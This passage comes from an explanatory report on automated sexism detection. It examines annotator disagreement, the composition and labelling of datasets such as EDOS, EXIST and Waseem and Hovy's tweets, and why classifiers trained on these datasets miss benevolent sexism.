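This gives a probability of 0.97 for the hostile text and 0.35 for the benevolent one. With five annotators, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.32. Adding annotators improves the labels on hostile texts but worsens those on benevolent texts, because voting corrects random mistakes but not mistakes that most annotators share.

The test set has the same problem, so the usual evaluation does not reveal it. With five such annotators, about 32 of 100 benevolent texts would be labelled "sexist" and the other 68 "not sexist". A detector that flagged 24 of the 32 and none of the 68 would have a measured recall of 0.75 on benevolent sexism, but a recall of 0.24 by the psychologists' definition. A much better detector that flagged all 100 would be scored as having 68 false positives.

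Annotators can identify sexist statements accurately. Samory and colleagues collected 764 statements from psychological questionnaires about sexism and related attitudes, and asked five crowdworkers to judge whether each was sexist. The majority judgement matched the questionnaires' own scoring for 743 statements, or 97 per cent. Most of the 21 errors concerned benevolent sexism or sexism against men, roughly as psychological research predicts.

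That result is probably close to the best case. Samory and colleagues admitted only workers who labelled at least four out of five sentences correctly in a qualification test. Questionnaire statements are also complete, general claims, while a tweet may be only part of a joke. And if benevolent statements made up only a small part of the 764, the error rate on them could be well above 3 per cent.

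The same kind of annotators had more trouble with tweets. Samory and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 for whether the phrasing was sexist but 0.62 for the content. For 19 per cent of the texts, no content category got three of the five votes. Benevolent sexism is civilly phrased almost by definition, so annotators have to identify it from the content, where they agree less.

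A few extra words can change whether people judge a tweet sexist. Samory and colleagues collected one set of tweets by searching for the phrase "call me sexist, but". In a pilot study, annotators who saw the phrase were more likely to judge the rest of the tweet sexist, so the researchers removed it before the main annotation. Such a disclaimer prompts readers to look for sexism, and sexist compliments seldom include one.

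*Explaining Matters* (Khan, Jhumka and Pergola, 2025) provides the most detailed figures on disagreement by type of sexism. It examines EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), a collection of social media comments, largely from Reddit and Gab, whose sexist comments fall into eleven categories. Three annotators labelled each comment. The table shows how often all three agreed and how often all three chose different labels. In the remaining cases, two of the three agreed.

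| EDOS category | Comments | All three agreed | All three differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual slurs, profanities and insults | 910 | 28.9% | 21.5% |
| Descriptive attacks | 1,024 | 17.9% | 32.1% |
| Aggressive and emotive attacks | 961 | 16.5% | 33.6% |
| Incitement and encouragement of harm | 363 | 19.8% | 39.1% |
| Dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification | 286 | 13.9% | 40.2% |
| Threats of harm | 80 | 16.2% | 43.7% |
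| Supporting systemic discrimination | 368 | 9.8% | 50.0% |
| Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 107 | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice | 68 | 2.9% | 57.4% |
| Immutable gender differences and stereotypes | 596 | 6.8% | 62.1% |
| Backhanded gendered compliments | 91 | 0% | 79.1% |

Khan and colleagues write that disagreement on backhanded compliments exceeds 57 per cent, but their own counts are higher. All three annotators differed on 79 per cent of these comments in the whole dataset, and on 83 per cent (15 of 18) in the part reserved for testing. They never agreed unanimously. Slurs had the least disagreement, and the three categories with the most disagreement depend least on abusive wording.

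Annotators also disagree about sexism that isn't subtle. All three chose different labels for 44 per cent of threats of harm, presumably because a threat can look much like incitement. Many backhanded compliments could just as reasonably be labelled as stereotypes. When three annotators choose three different labels, at most one can have chosen "not sexist", so at least two saw sexism of some kind in about 72 of the 91 backhanded compliments. Disagreement about the kind of sexism does little harm to a detector that only has to separate sexist from non-sexist texts. It matters more when measuring recall on backhanded compliments, because three other annotators might have put different comments in that category.

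The table also includes only comments whose final label was one of the eleven categories. If annotators judged a compliment harmless and nobody overruled them, it was labelled "not sexist" and is not in the table. The figures therefore show that people find subtle sexism hard to classify, but they don't measure how much of it annotators overlooked.

### Is a missed compliment a mistake?

So far, this report has treated a detector's "not sexist" label on a benevolent text as an error, which many people would dispute. According to In-Mind, the actor Catherine Deneuve co-signed a 2018 petition in *Le Monde* which said that gallantry is not a chauvinist aggression. If sensible readers disagree about whether a compliment is sexist, a detector that lets it through may match the judgement of some of them. On this view, low recall on benevolent sexism reflects a disagreement about what "sexist" means,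 which better training data wouldn't resolve.

The objection is strongest when the readers are women, since benevolent sexism supposedly harms them. Many women endorse it, and Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues set out two explanations. The first, the "knowing bargain", is that women understand that chivalry belongs to an unequal arrangement and accept it as compensation, or as protection from men's hostility. Women endorse benevolent sexism most in countries where men are most hostile, which fits this explanation. The second, "false consciousness", is that women accept benevolent sexism because they don't see what it does. To support this, Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues cite studies in which women who learned about its consequences recognised it as sexism, endorsed it less and found benevolent sexists less attractive.

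Their experiments support the second account, because participants misjudged which other attitudes go with benevolent sexism. This is decent evidence that people misunderstand the attitude in general. But a woman could be wrong about what chivalrous men tend to believe and still be right that her colleague meant nothing by holding the door. She could also know the research and still decide that "sexist" is too strong a word for the gesture.

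Whether a remark seems sexist also depends on context. "You're surprisingly good at this" could be condescension from a manager or teasing from a sister. Montesclaros's participants rated hostile behaviour differently depending on whether a man or a woman was responsible, and a detector given only the text can't reproduce both judgements. Samory and colleagues allowed for missing context by giving annotators the option "maybe sexist: can't tell without context".

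Projects also differ in what they count as sexist. *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy, 2025) uses the EXIST 2024 tweets. Its instructions, which derive from that dataset's guidelines, count a tweet as positive if it is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour. If a woman tweeted, "My boss says the team needs a woman's refined taste," the tweet would count as positive under those instructions. Samory and colleagues' guidelines limit "sexist" content to direct statements of a sexist opinion, so the same tweet would probably count as not sexist.

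Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that culture, age and gender influence what people perceive as sexist, and the EXIST data keeps some of that variation. Six people label each tweet, a woman and a man from each of three age groups, and researchers can train a model on the share who call it sexist instead of the majority vote. If two of the six call a compliment sexist, a majority vote sets the *y* in the training formula to 0, while the share sets it to 0.33, so training pushes the model's probability towards 0.33 instead of zero. Using the share doesn't help when all six annotators miss the sexism in a tweet, and Tavarez-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that treating sexism purely as a matter of individual perception may obscure the experience of vulnerable groups.

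In-Mind responds to Deneuve that a remark's effect matters more than the intention behind it or how people receive it. Under its definition, an action is sexist if it reflects an evaluation of someone based on gender and helps to keep women's status unequal. This definition makes sense for criticising a social practice, but it is hard to apply to a single tweet because annotators can't run a job-interview experiment to measure each tweet's effect. In-Mind also offers a more practical rule: compliments on stereotypically feminine qualities are a problem, but praise for professional achievement is not. Annotators could use that rule, though it needs an exception for remarks like "smart for a girl", which praise one woman's competence while implying that other women are less competent.

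### What a questionnaire can settle

Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by stating a definition in advance and judging the detector against it. Samory and colleagues took their definition from the questionnaires. A social psychologist on the team sorted the questionnaire statements into four kinds of sexist content: expectations about how women and men should behave, stereotypes and comparisons, endorsement of inequality, and denial of inequality or rejection of feminism. Annotators then matched each text to a category, guided by examples, so they did not have to rely on their own sense of the word "sexist". An annotator who found a compliment charming could still recognise that it expressed a stereotype.

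Annotators only need to apply a definition, which is easier than giving up a belief. This difference matters because attitudes may be slow to change. According to an article from SPSP, a professional society of social psychologists, interventions against ambivalent sexism are rare, and hostile sexism may be easier to change than benevolent sexism.

Annotators who share a written definition still disagree on some cases, as the kappa of 0.62 shows. Two careful definitions can also conflict. When Samory and colleagues applied theirs to 678 tweets that Jha and Mamidi had collected as benevolent sexism, annotators judged only 183 of them sexist. But a written definition does let people check whether a detector missed something. If attributing purity to women is sexist under the guidelines, a detector built to follow them makes an error when it doesn't flag such a statement, whether or not Deneuve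 would consider the statement sexist.

Samory and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of using questionnaires to judge messages, which is that questionnaires measure attitudes and not behaviour. Glick and Fiske validated the ASI using people's average scores, which predicted attitudes towards women. They did not establish whether each of the 22 statements is sexist on its own. Someone who agrees mildly with one statement about chivalry and rejects the other ten benevolent ones gets a low benevolent score.

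People answering a questionnaire are also told to agree or disagree with each statement, so the meaning of their answers is clear. On social media, people quote statements, mock them and set them to music. The questionnaires leave out most of what makes tweets hard to interpret, and Samory and colleagues narrowed them further by removing statements that referred to particular countries or whose meaning depended on the reader's gender. They also had to add categories for sexist phrasing, because questionnaires about opinions don't cover plain insults.

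Barreto, Ramos and colleagues note in *What hostile and benevolent sexism communicate about women’s warmth and competence* that earlier work had concentrated on the effects of endorsing sexist views. Their three studies instead examined what people take hostile and benevolent messages to imply about how women and men are and ought to be, which is much the same question an annotator faces with every tweet.

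Questionnaire statements are still useful for testing a detector, as long as they aren't treated as a sample of online speech. "Women have a better moral sense than men" is an explicit claim about women in general, and readers can recognise it as a stereotype without knowing who said it. Missing context therefore doesn't explain a detector's failure to flag it. A failure to flag "You look lovely today" is harder to interpret, because the detector or the label may be wrong, or the remark may not be sexist.

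## What the training datasets contain

Annotators can only label the texts researchers give them, so a form of sexism can be missing from a dataset before labelling begins. Researchers seldom collect posts at random, because abusive ones are rare. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that abuse could make up as little as 0.1 or 1 per cent of posts, and sexism is only part of that. At 0.1 per cent, a team that labelled 10,000 random posts would find about ten abusive ones. Most teams instead search for words they expect in sexist posts, such as slurs and sexist hashtags, so they mostly find the kinds of sexism they already had in mind.

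### Waseem and Hovy's hate speech tweets

In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) built a collection of tweets that several later projects have reused. They searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and terms about minorities, noted which terms kept recurring in hateful tweets, and chose 17 search terms. They collected 136,052 tweets with these terms over two months and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither.

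Few of the 17 terms are slurs. The terms most likely to turn up sexist posts include "feminazi", "WomenAgainstFeminism", "notallmen", "gamergate" (a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry) and "MKR", for *My Kitchen Rules*. Most of these refer to disputes in which people were already angry. Someone could say that women are too pure for politics without using any of these terms.

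The labelling rules have a similar slant. A tweet counted as offensive if it met any of eleven criteria, such as using a slur, trying to silence a minority, or negatively stereotyping one. No criterion mentions positive stereotypes. An annotator might treat "women are purer than men" as an unfounded claim that distorts views of a minority, or as a defence of sexism, but the label "neither" would be more natural.

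Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves, then asked a 25-year-old woman studying gender studies to review their labels. Sexism accounted for 85 per cent of the disagreements, and 98 per cent of the reviewer's changes were to "neither". One disputed tweet, which Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist, only called something on *My Kitchen Rules* horrible and included a hashtag about lemon tarts. They write that they often preferred the "sexist" label when a tweet lacked context. This would have filled the sexist class with general hostility towards the programme's contestants.

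None of the ten most frequent words in the sexist tweets is a slur. Leaving out common function words, they are "not", "sexist", "#mkr", "women", "kat", "girls", "like", "call", "#notsexist" and "female". "Sexist" probably ranks so high because people wrote things like "call me sexist, but". Fragments of one gendered slur appear among the letter sequences that best predicted the label, along with fragments of "sexist", "Kat" and "girl". Abusive words therefore help to identify sexism in this collection, but so do ordinary words and names.

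### Benevolent sexism collected by phrase

Jha and Mamidi concluded that Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets were all hostile, and set out to collect benevolent ones. They searched Twitter for phrases and hashtags they associated with benevolent sexism, including "as good as a man", "like a man", "smart for a girl", "love of a woman", #womensday and #adaywithoutwomen. The search returned 95,292 tweets, and they kept those that expressed one of the three benevolent beliefs in ambivalent sexism theory. Three 23-year-old feminists checked the selection, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.74.

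Jha and Mamidi kept 7,205 benevolently sexist tweets, but only 712 were unique, and the rest were retweets. For comparison, they used Waseem and Hovy's tweets, which included 2,254 unique hostile tweets and 7,129 unique "Others". On average, each benevolent tweet appears about ten times in the full data and each hostile one 1.5 times. Jha and Mamidi think people share benevolent sexism more because it seems harmless or even romantic. That is plausible, but a few very popular tweets could produce the same average.

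To measure tone, they added up positive and negative scores for the phrases in each tweet, using published word lists. The classes differed sharply:

| Tone | Benevolent | Hostile | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83% | 3% | 7% |
| Negative | 3% | 86% | 16% |
| Neutral | 14% | 10% | 77% |

These figures offer a rough test of the reversed-sentiment mechanism, in which a model learns from hostile data that warm words are a sign of harmlessness. If the percentages apply to the unique tweets, then in Waseem and Hovy's data alone about 63 per cent of negative tweets are sexist, compared with 12 per cent of positive and 4 per cent of neutral ones. A model trained on this data would certainly learn to associate anger with sexism. But it would have no reason to treat a warm tweet as safer than a neutral one, so reversed sentiment may be weaker here than the theory suggests. (Adding up word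 scores is a crude way to measure tone, and individual words such as "love" could still count against the "sexist" label.)

Jha and Mamidi then trained models to sort tweets into the three classes. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which used the same kind of word counts as logistic regression and placed the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Another was a neural network that read the words in order.

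| Class | SVM precision | SVM recall | SVM F1 | Neural network F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Hostile | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Others | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Both models did better on benevolent sexism than on hostile sexism, even though the hostile class had three times as many examples. If benevolent sexism were simply harder to detect, one would expect the reverse. The result doesn't contradict the claim that detectors trained on overt sexism may miss benevolent sexism, because these models had benevolent tweets in their training data. But it still needs explaining, since Jha and Mamidi describe benevolent sexism as the form that is difficult to pinpoint.

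### Why the benevolent class was easy

The most likely explanation is how Jha and Mamidi assembled the classes. They collected every benevolent tweet by searching for particular phrases, so nearly all of those tweets should contain one. The tweets in the other two classes came from Waseem and Hovy's search, which used entirely different terms. A model could therefore identify most benevolent tweets by recognising the search phrases, without learning anything about condescension. Eight of the ten most frequent words in the benevolent tweets appear in Jha and Mamidi's listed search terms: "man", "woman", "like", "love", "good", "girl", #womensday and #adaywithoutwomen.

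Jha and Mamidi searched Twitter for phrases such as "like a man" and judged only 7.6 per cent of the tweets they found to be benevolently sexist. They left the other 88,000 or so out of the "Others" class, though these presumably included harmless tweets, such as ones about a toddler who snores like a man. "Like a man" therefore became strong evidence of benevolent sexism in the dataset, although it is weak evidence on Twitter. Including the harmless tweets would have made the task much harder. A detector that flagged every tweet containing a search phrase would have a precision of about 0.08 on the search results, whereas the SVM achieved 0.97 on the finished dataset.

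The hostile tweets came from the same search as the "Others", so both classes contain tweets about *My Kitchen Rules* and about feminism, and a model has to find some other difference between them. Even so, the SVM's F1 of 0.48 on the hostile class is poor. By the percentages in the sentiment table, a rule that called every negative tweet hostile would score about 0.73. The SVM found only a third of the hostile tweets, and its low score seems to reflect a tendency to apply the label too sparingly as much as any real difficulty in recognising them.

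Jha and Mamidi acknowledge that their search terms biased the collection and probably missed many forms of benevolent sexism. A detector trained on this data might recognise "smart for a girl" but miss "the ladies needn't worry about the finances". Their F1 of 0.80 is good evidence that a model can learn a set of phrases, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to recognise benevolent sexism.

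### The same tweets, relabelled

Samory and colleagues checked the labels of both collections against their codebook, an annotation guide based on psychological questionnaires. To test its four categories of sexist content, they asked five crowdworkers to sort 91 sexist statements from the questionnaires. At least three crowdworkers agreed on 78 statements, and their choice matched the researchers' own for 63 of those. The match was almost perfect for behavioural expectations and stereotypes, the two categories that cover most benevolent sexism, but only about 50 per cent for statements that endorse or deny inequality.

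Five annotators then judged each tweet, and the majority decided.

| Tweets | Relabelled | Judged sexist | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and Mamidi's "benevolent" | 678 | 183 | 27% |
| Waseem and Hovy's "sexist" | 678 | 278 | 41% |
| Waseem and Hovy's "neither" | 678 | 8 | 1% |
| Found by searching for "call me sexist, but" | 1,280 | 773 | 60% |

Most of the tweets in the two classes labeled sexist were not sexist by this standard. Some of the hostile tweets were vicious but not about women in general, such as one that wished repeatedly that Kat, a woman on *My Kitchen Rules*, would be run over by a bus. About half of the uncivil tweets in that class were not sexist. The benevolent class also contained misplaced tweets. In one, a woman refused to join #adaywithoutwomen because she was strong and self-sufficient and didn't need the attention. Samory and colleagues class this as a rejection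 of feminism, which counts as sexist under their codebook but isn't a positive stereotype. They suspect that earlier annotators chose the label because of the hashtag.

The figure for hostile tweets is fairly believable, because Waseem and Hovy's reviewer had also wanted to remove many "sexist" labels. The 27 per cent for benevolent tweets is probably too low by the psychologists' definition. The codebook required a direct statement of a sexist opinion, and ordinary annotators tend to miss benevolent sexism, and majority voting makes this worse. Jha and Mamidi's share is probably too high, because their annotators were checking tweets that someone had already selected as benevolent. The true share by the psychologists' definition may well lie between the two.

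The relabelling also suggests that Waseem and Hovy's collection contained little benevolent sexism, since so few of the "neither" tweets were sexist. Missing examples are therefore a bigger problem than wrong labels for a detector trained on the collection.

Using the original annotations, Samory and colleagues also tested a simple rule that labels a tweet sexist if it contains any word that is gendered by definition, such as "mother" or "waitress". The rule can't distinguish "women are stupid" from "the women caught an early train", yet it reached a macro-F1 of 73 per cent at separating Jha and Mamidi's two sexist classes from the "Others". It worked because the sexist tweets usually mention women or men and the others often don't. A trained model could get a similar score in the same way, so a respectable score on this data doesn't show that the model can recognise sexism.

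### Are the datasets really full of slurs?

Wiegand and colleagues' count of abusive words showed that most of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset contain no slurs or insults, and the relabelling confirms this. The argument that detectors miss subtle sexism started from the opposite premise about training data. Samory and colleagues found that most tweets in every collection they examined were phrased civilly, so whether they were sexist depended on their content.

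Most of the sexist tweets that Samory and colleagues identified express stereotypes or comparisons, and the next largest group express expectations about how women should behave. One example, which says that girls shouldn't be allowed to commentate on football games, contains no abuse but is plainly hostile to women in that job. So Waseem and Hovy's tweets give a detector a fair amount of politely worded hostile sexism to train on, but very little benevolent sexism.

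A lack of civil examples can't fully explain why such a detector misses "Men are better leaders than women". The detector may also have relied on topics such as football or on the style of particular users. A lack of examples is still a good explanation if it misses "Women should be cherished". The premise that detectors are trained on overt abuse could still hold for other datasets, such as the expletive-heavy hate speech collections that ElSherief and colleagues reviewed, but it has to be checked for each one.

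### EDOS

EDOS, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues introduced, was an attempt to escape the limits of keyword search. It has 20,000 comments, half from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and half from Reddit. The Reddit comments come from 24 forums in four communities: incels, men's rights activists, pick-up artists and "Men Going Their Own Way", who blame women and feminism for corrupting society. From a pool of a million posts per platform, Kirk and colleagues drew 10,000 by six methods:

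- 1,000 posts with a sexist keyword, such as a gendered slur
- 1,000 with a sexist keyword and a word such as "she" or "girl"
- 1,000 spread evenly from the lowest to the highest scores on Perspective, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is
- 1,000 spread in the same way over the scores of a sexism classifier that they had trained on seven earlier datasets
- 1,000 on which those two scores differed by at least 0.8
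- 5,000 chosen by combining words about women with other Perspective scores, such as those for identity attacks or sexually explicit language

This sampling covers a much wider range of posts than a list of hashtags would. Sampling across all toxicity scores brings in calm posts as well as angry ones, and posts whose toxicity and sexism scores differ could include civil sexism. But half of the dataset comes from the last method. If Kirk and colleagues mostly chose high scores, as their examples suggest, that half favours aggressive and sexual posts. The sexism classifier was also trained on earlier datasets, so it may have reproduced some of their gaps. The choice of communities must also matter, since incel forums are unlikely to contain much chivalrous sexism.

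All 19 annotators were women who had passed a 200-entry screening test, and experts settled disagreements among them. Kirk and colleagues had first tried crowdworkers on the same 200 entries. The crowd's majority vote flagged 96 per cent of the sexist entries but correctly labelled only 4 per cent of the non-sexist ones. The trained annotators' majority vote was right 96 per cent of the time. Psychological studies suggest that ordinary readers under-report benevolent sexism, but people who know they are looking for sexism can also label too much as sexist.

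In the dataset, sexism means any abuse directed at women because of their gender, whether explicit or implicit. Kirk and colleagues group the dataset's eleven kinds of sexism into four categories. The table shows how many of the 970 sexist comments in the test set belong to each category.

| Category | What it covers | Test comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threatening women or encouraging others to harm them | 89 | 9% |
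| Derogation | Insulting, demeaning or dehumanising women | 454 | 47% |
| Animosity | Implicit or subtle sexism, including stereotypes and benevolent sexism | 333 | 34% |
| Prejudiced discussion | Denying or justifying discrimination and mistreatment | 94 | 10% |

More than half of the animosity category, which seems the closest to subtle sexism, consists of gendered slurs used casually (182 comments), as in telling a man to stop being a bitch. Another 119 comments assert natural differences between the sexes. The rest are 18 backhanded compliments and 14 condescending explanations. A detector could therefore do fairly well on animosity by recognising slurs, so its score for the whole category is weak evidence that it can detect subtle sexism.

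Backhanded compliments are the category closest to benevolent sexism. They include praise that implies women are frail or helpless, such as calling women delicate flowers who need to be cherished. Together with condescending explanations, they make up 32 of the 970 sexist test comments, so missing every one would lower a detector's recall by about 3.3 percentage points. A detector that made no other mistakes would still have a macro-F1 of 0.99. The best system in the competition that Kirk and colleagues ran scored 0.87, so a complete failure on these two categories could easily go unnoticed.

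The small numbers also make recall hard to measure. If a detector catches 9 of the 18 compliments, its recall on similar comments could plausibly be between about 30 and 70 per cent. The training set has only 111 comments in the two categories, compared with 10,602 non-sexist ones.

Subtle sexism in the broader sense is more common. Adding claims about natural differences and all prejudiced discussion to the 32 comments gives 245, a quarter of the sexist test set. The count is rough because some of those comments may contain insults, and some of the "descriptive attacks" under derogation, not counted here, may be politely worded. But it suggests that a model trained on EDOS sees many more examples of stereotypes and the denial of discrimination than of compliments.

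Kirk and colleagues chose not to balance the categories, reasoning that some kinds of sexism are rarer online than others. They may be right, but a sample drawn mostly by keywords and toxicity scores can't show how rare benevolent sexism is.

### Newer datasets for subtler sexism

Three other projects tried to capture subtle sexism by changing how they searched, where they looked, or how they defined it.

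*Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) describes the tweets used in EXIST, a series of competitions on detecting sexism in English and Spanish. The organisers started with more than 400 expressions. Many were common ways of belittling women's role in society, and others appeared less often in sexist contexts. The organisers downloaded over eight million tweets, dropped the rarer expressions, and took about 20 training tweets for each of the remaining 346. No author contributed more than one tweet. The finished dataset has 10,034 tweets.

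This design addresses two weaknesses of the older collections. A model can't learn the style of a few prolific users, as it could with Waseem and Hovy's data. Sexist and non-sexist tweets also come from the same searches, so a phrase is less likely to reveal the label than in Jha and Mamidi's data. The test tweets date from later months than the training tweets but contain the same expressions, so a model could still rely on those expressions to some extent.

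EXIST has no separate label for benevolent sexism. The nearest of its five categories is "stereotyping and dominance", which covers claims that women are more or less suited to certain tasks, or inferior to men. One example from Plaza and colleagues is a complaint that most women no longer want to develop a good character. If a detector did well on such complaints and badly on praise for women's gentleness, the category score wouldn't show the difference.

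Sheppard, Richter and colleagues (2024) avoided social media in *Biasly* because they worried that its blatant misogyny would drown out subtler examples in training. They considered business emails, found too little misogyny in them, and settled on subtitles from American films of the previous ten years. Each of their 10,000 texts is three sentences long. They found 70 per cent of the texts by searching for neutral words such as "she", "her" and "women", and chose the rest at random. This seems the fairest search described here, since it relies on almost no assumptions about how people express sexism. But screenwriters invented the dialogue, so it may differ from what people write online.

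Ten annotators with training in gender studies or linguistics labelled the texts, three to each, and Sheppard and colleagues counted a text as misogynistic if at least one of the three said so. This rule catches more subtle sexism but also mislabels more harmless texts. In the earlier voting example, a majority of three annotators caught a benevolent text 35 per cent of the time, while at least one of the three caught it 78 per cent of the time. If each annotator wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless texts, the majority rule mislabels under 1 per cent of them and the one-vote rule about 14 per cent. *Biasly* has 3,159 texts labelled misogynistic under the one-vote rule, though only 19 per cent of the individual judgements were positive.

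The most common type of misogyny was trivialisation, which includes infantilising and paternalistic language. In one example, a speaker calls a woman "girl" while asking for a moment alone. Another category, gender stereotypes, explicitly includes positive ones, such as the belief that women are more nurturing and therefore good at raising children. Training on this data should expose a detector to far more everyday condescension than training on EDOS.

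Even so, slurs may have helped the models. Sheppard and colleagues trained a model to assign the misogynistic texts to twelve categories. Of the 102 test texts that it categorised perfectly, 11 contained the word "bitch", compared with 2 of the 213 that it got wrong. These numbers are small, and most of the perfectly categorised texts did not contain the word, but the difference suggests that a few overt examples can be easy to learn even in a collection built around subtle ones.

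*BiaSWE* (Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues, 2025) presents a Swedish dataset with an unusually broad definition of misogyny. The definition covers the celebration of traditional gender roles and the need to "protect" women, so it includes benevolent sexism without using the term. Seven experts from the humanities, social sciences and civil society labelled 450 posts from Flashback, a large internet forum. Of these, 243 were judged misogynistic by at least one expert, and 139 by every expert who read them.

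However, the procedure limited when the broader definition could apply. Experts first decided whether a post was hate speech, and if they said no, the post automatically counted as not misogynistic. An expert would have had to call a sincere post about protecting women hate speech before the broader definition could apply to it. The posts also came from a search for 118 key terms, which Kukk and colleagues say favoured explicit misogyny. With only 450 posts, the dataset is more useful as a trial of the method than as training data.

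Some researchers have used reports of sexism instead of sexist remarks. *An Adaptive Supervised Contrastive Learning Framework for Implicit Sexism Detection* (2025) uses 13,023 accounts of sexism from a website, which Kirk and colleagues identify as the Everyday Sexism Project. The accounts cover a wide range of sexism, and each has one or more of 23 labels. But a woman describing a patronising boss writes from her own point of view, usually with some annoyance, and a model trained on such accounts may learn to recognise complaints about condescension better than condescension itself. Hopkins-Doyle and colleagues also found that few of the reports on that site concern benevolent sexism.

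Image and video datasets have also concentrated on hostile sexism. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), which introduces a dataset of sexist social media videos, finds that most comparable work deals with misogyny in memes.

Testing directly whether detectors catch benevolent sexism requires data that labels it separately, which few projects provide. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* does, and a speech can receive both the hostile and benevolent labels, whereas Jha and Mamidi gave each tweet only one class. However, the parliamentary paper defines benevolent sexism more narrowly than Glick and Fiske do. Praise for women's purity or tenderness counts only if the speaker uses it to justify restricting their roles. Read strictly, that definition would exclude a speech that only called women morally finer than men, even though on the ASI, agreeing with that idea indicates benevolent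 sexism.

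## Transfer from one dataset to another

A model with no labelled examples of benevolent sexism might still recognise some of it because of pretraining, so a gap in the training data doesn't prove that a detector will fail. Researchers can check by testing the detector on another dataset. Detectors usually score worse there, but it is often unclear why, or whether they are missing sexism or raising false alarms.

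### How to read a transfer score

Suppose a detector trained on dataset A scores 0.90 on A's test set and 0.60 on dataset B. The fall of 0.30 could reflect poor transfer, but B may also be harder, with more ambiguous texts or less consistent labels. To separate the two causes, researchers can train a second detector of the same kind on B and test it on B. If it scores 0.65, only 0.05 of the fall is due to poor transfer, and the rest reflects the difficulty of B. A score of 0.88 would mean that poor transfer accounts for nearly all of the fall.

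A transfer score also needs a baseline for comparison. On a test set split equally between sexist and non-sexist texts, tossing a coin gives a macro-F1 of about 0.50, and flagging every text gives 0.33. But some papers report F1 for the sexist class alone, and by that measure flagging every text gives 0.67.

Finally, the claim that detectors miss subtle sexism is about recall, so a fall in F1 caused by false alarms doesn't support it.

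### From tweets to questionnaire statements

Samory and colleagues tested detectors on their 764 questionnaire statements, of which 536 are sexist and 228 are not. The non-sexist ones reject a sexist belief, for example by saying that girls deserve as much freedom as boys. Both classes are politely worded and about women and men, so a detector can't separate them by tone or topic.

There were three training datasets. The first combined Jha and Mamidi's benevolent tweets with Waseem and Hovy's hostile and neutral ones, the second consisted of the "call me sexist, but" tweets, and the third, an "omnibus" set, mixed all of these with questionnaire statements. The labels for the main experiments came from the team's own annotators.

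| Model | Training data | F1 on the statements |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Benevolent, hostile and neutral tweets with their original labels | 42% |
| BERT | Omnibus set | 60% |
| BERT | Omnibus set, with some sexist texts minimally edited to be harmless | 63% |
| Best model trained on the statements | Questionnaire statements | 72% |

Models trained and tested on the first collection of tweets scored over 90 per cent, while the logistic model scored 42 per cent on the statements. A good part of this drop comes from the difficulty of the statements, since even the best model trained on them reached only 72 per cent. Balancing the classes also left only a few hundred statements for training. The logistic model still scored 30 points below the best model trained on the statements, though some of that gap may reflect the type of model.

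A score of 42 per cent is worse than tossing a coin would get, assuming it is a macro-F1 on balanced classes like the other scores. Flagging one statement in eight at random, or seven in eight, would score about the same. One can't tell from the score whether the detector missed most of the sexist statements or flagged most of the egalitarian ones.

The omnibus training set includes questionnaire statements, the same kind of text as the test set, so the 63 per cent does not measure transfer from tweets alone. BERT would probably have scored lower if it had been trained only on tweets. The nine-point gap between 63 and 72 per cent therefore probably understates how much performance drops when a model trained on tweets is tested on statements.

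The labels also mattered, since every logistic model trained on the new labels beat the one trained on the original labels. Some of the original model's failure therefore probably came from labels based on a different idea of sexism, as well as from training on tweets.

These scores combine results for hostile statements, benevolent statements, denial of discrimination and some sexism against men. They are evidence that detectors transfer poorly to politely stated sexism in general, but not that benevolent statements were harder to detect than statements such as "Men are better leaders than women."

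### What the detectors had learned

Logistic regression gives each word a weight, so its mistakes are easier to explain than BERT's. The table lists the strongest weights Samory and colleagues found after training the model on the benevolent, hostile and neutral tweets with the new labels.

| Towards "sexist" | Weight | Away from "sexist" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| sexist | 3.83 | love | −1.28 |
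| girl | 2.94 | people | −1.11 |
| rt | 2.89 | kat | −1.07 |
| man | 2.05 | happy | −0.78 |
| not | 1.80 | without | −0.78 |

Two of the three strongest cues are of little use outside Twitter. "Rt" marks a retweet, and people use "sexist" when they discuss sexism or expect to be accused of it. Questionnaire statements are never retweets and seldom contain the word "sexist". The detector must then rely on words like "girl" and "man", which appear in both sexist and egalitarian statements.

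The weight of "kat", the name of a *My Kitchen Rules* contestant, shows how arbitrary a spurious cue can be. In Waseem and Hovy's original labels, the name was a sign of sexism. The new annotators decided that many attacks on her were nasty but not sexist, so her name became a sign of non-sexist text. Neither association would help a detector classify texts about anyone else.

The word "love" lowers the predicted probability of sexism, as expected from the reversed-sentiment mechanism. Its weight of −1.28 multiplies the predicted odds that a text is sexist by e^(−1.28), or about 0.28, so adding "love" at full strength would lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.29. The real effect is usually smaller because the model scales each word by its frequency. "Love" had a negative weight even though the training data included Jha and Mamidi's benevolent tweets. This may be because the new annotators had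 judged most of those tweets harmless, which would have put many affectionate tweets in the non-sexist class.

Samory and colleagues also tried Perspective, Google's tool for rating toxicity, as a sexism detector. They chose the threshold that worked best on the training texts and flagged every text that scored above it. On all the social media datasets, Perspective did worse than every other method, including a rule that flagged any text containing a gendered word.

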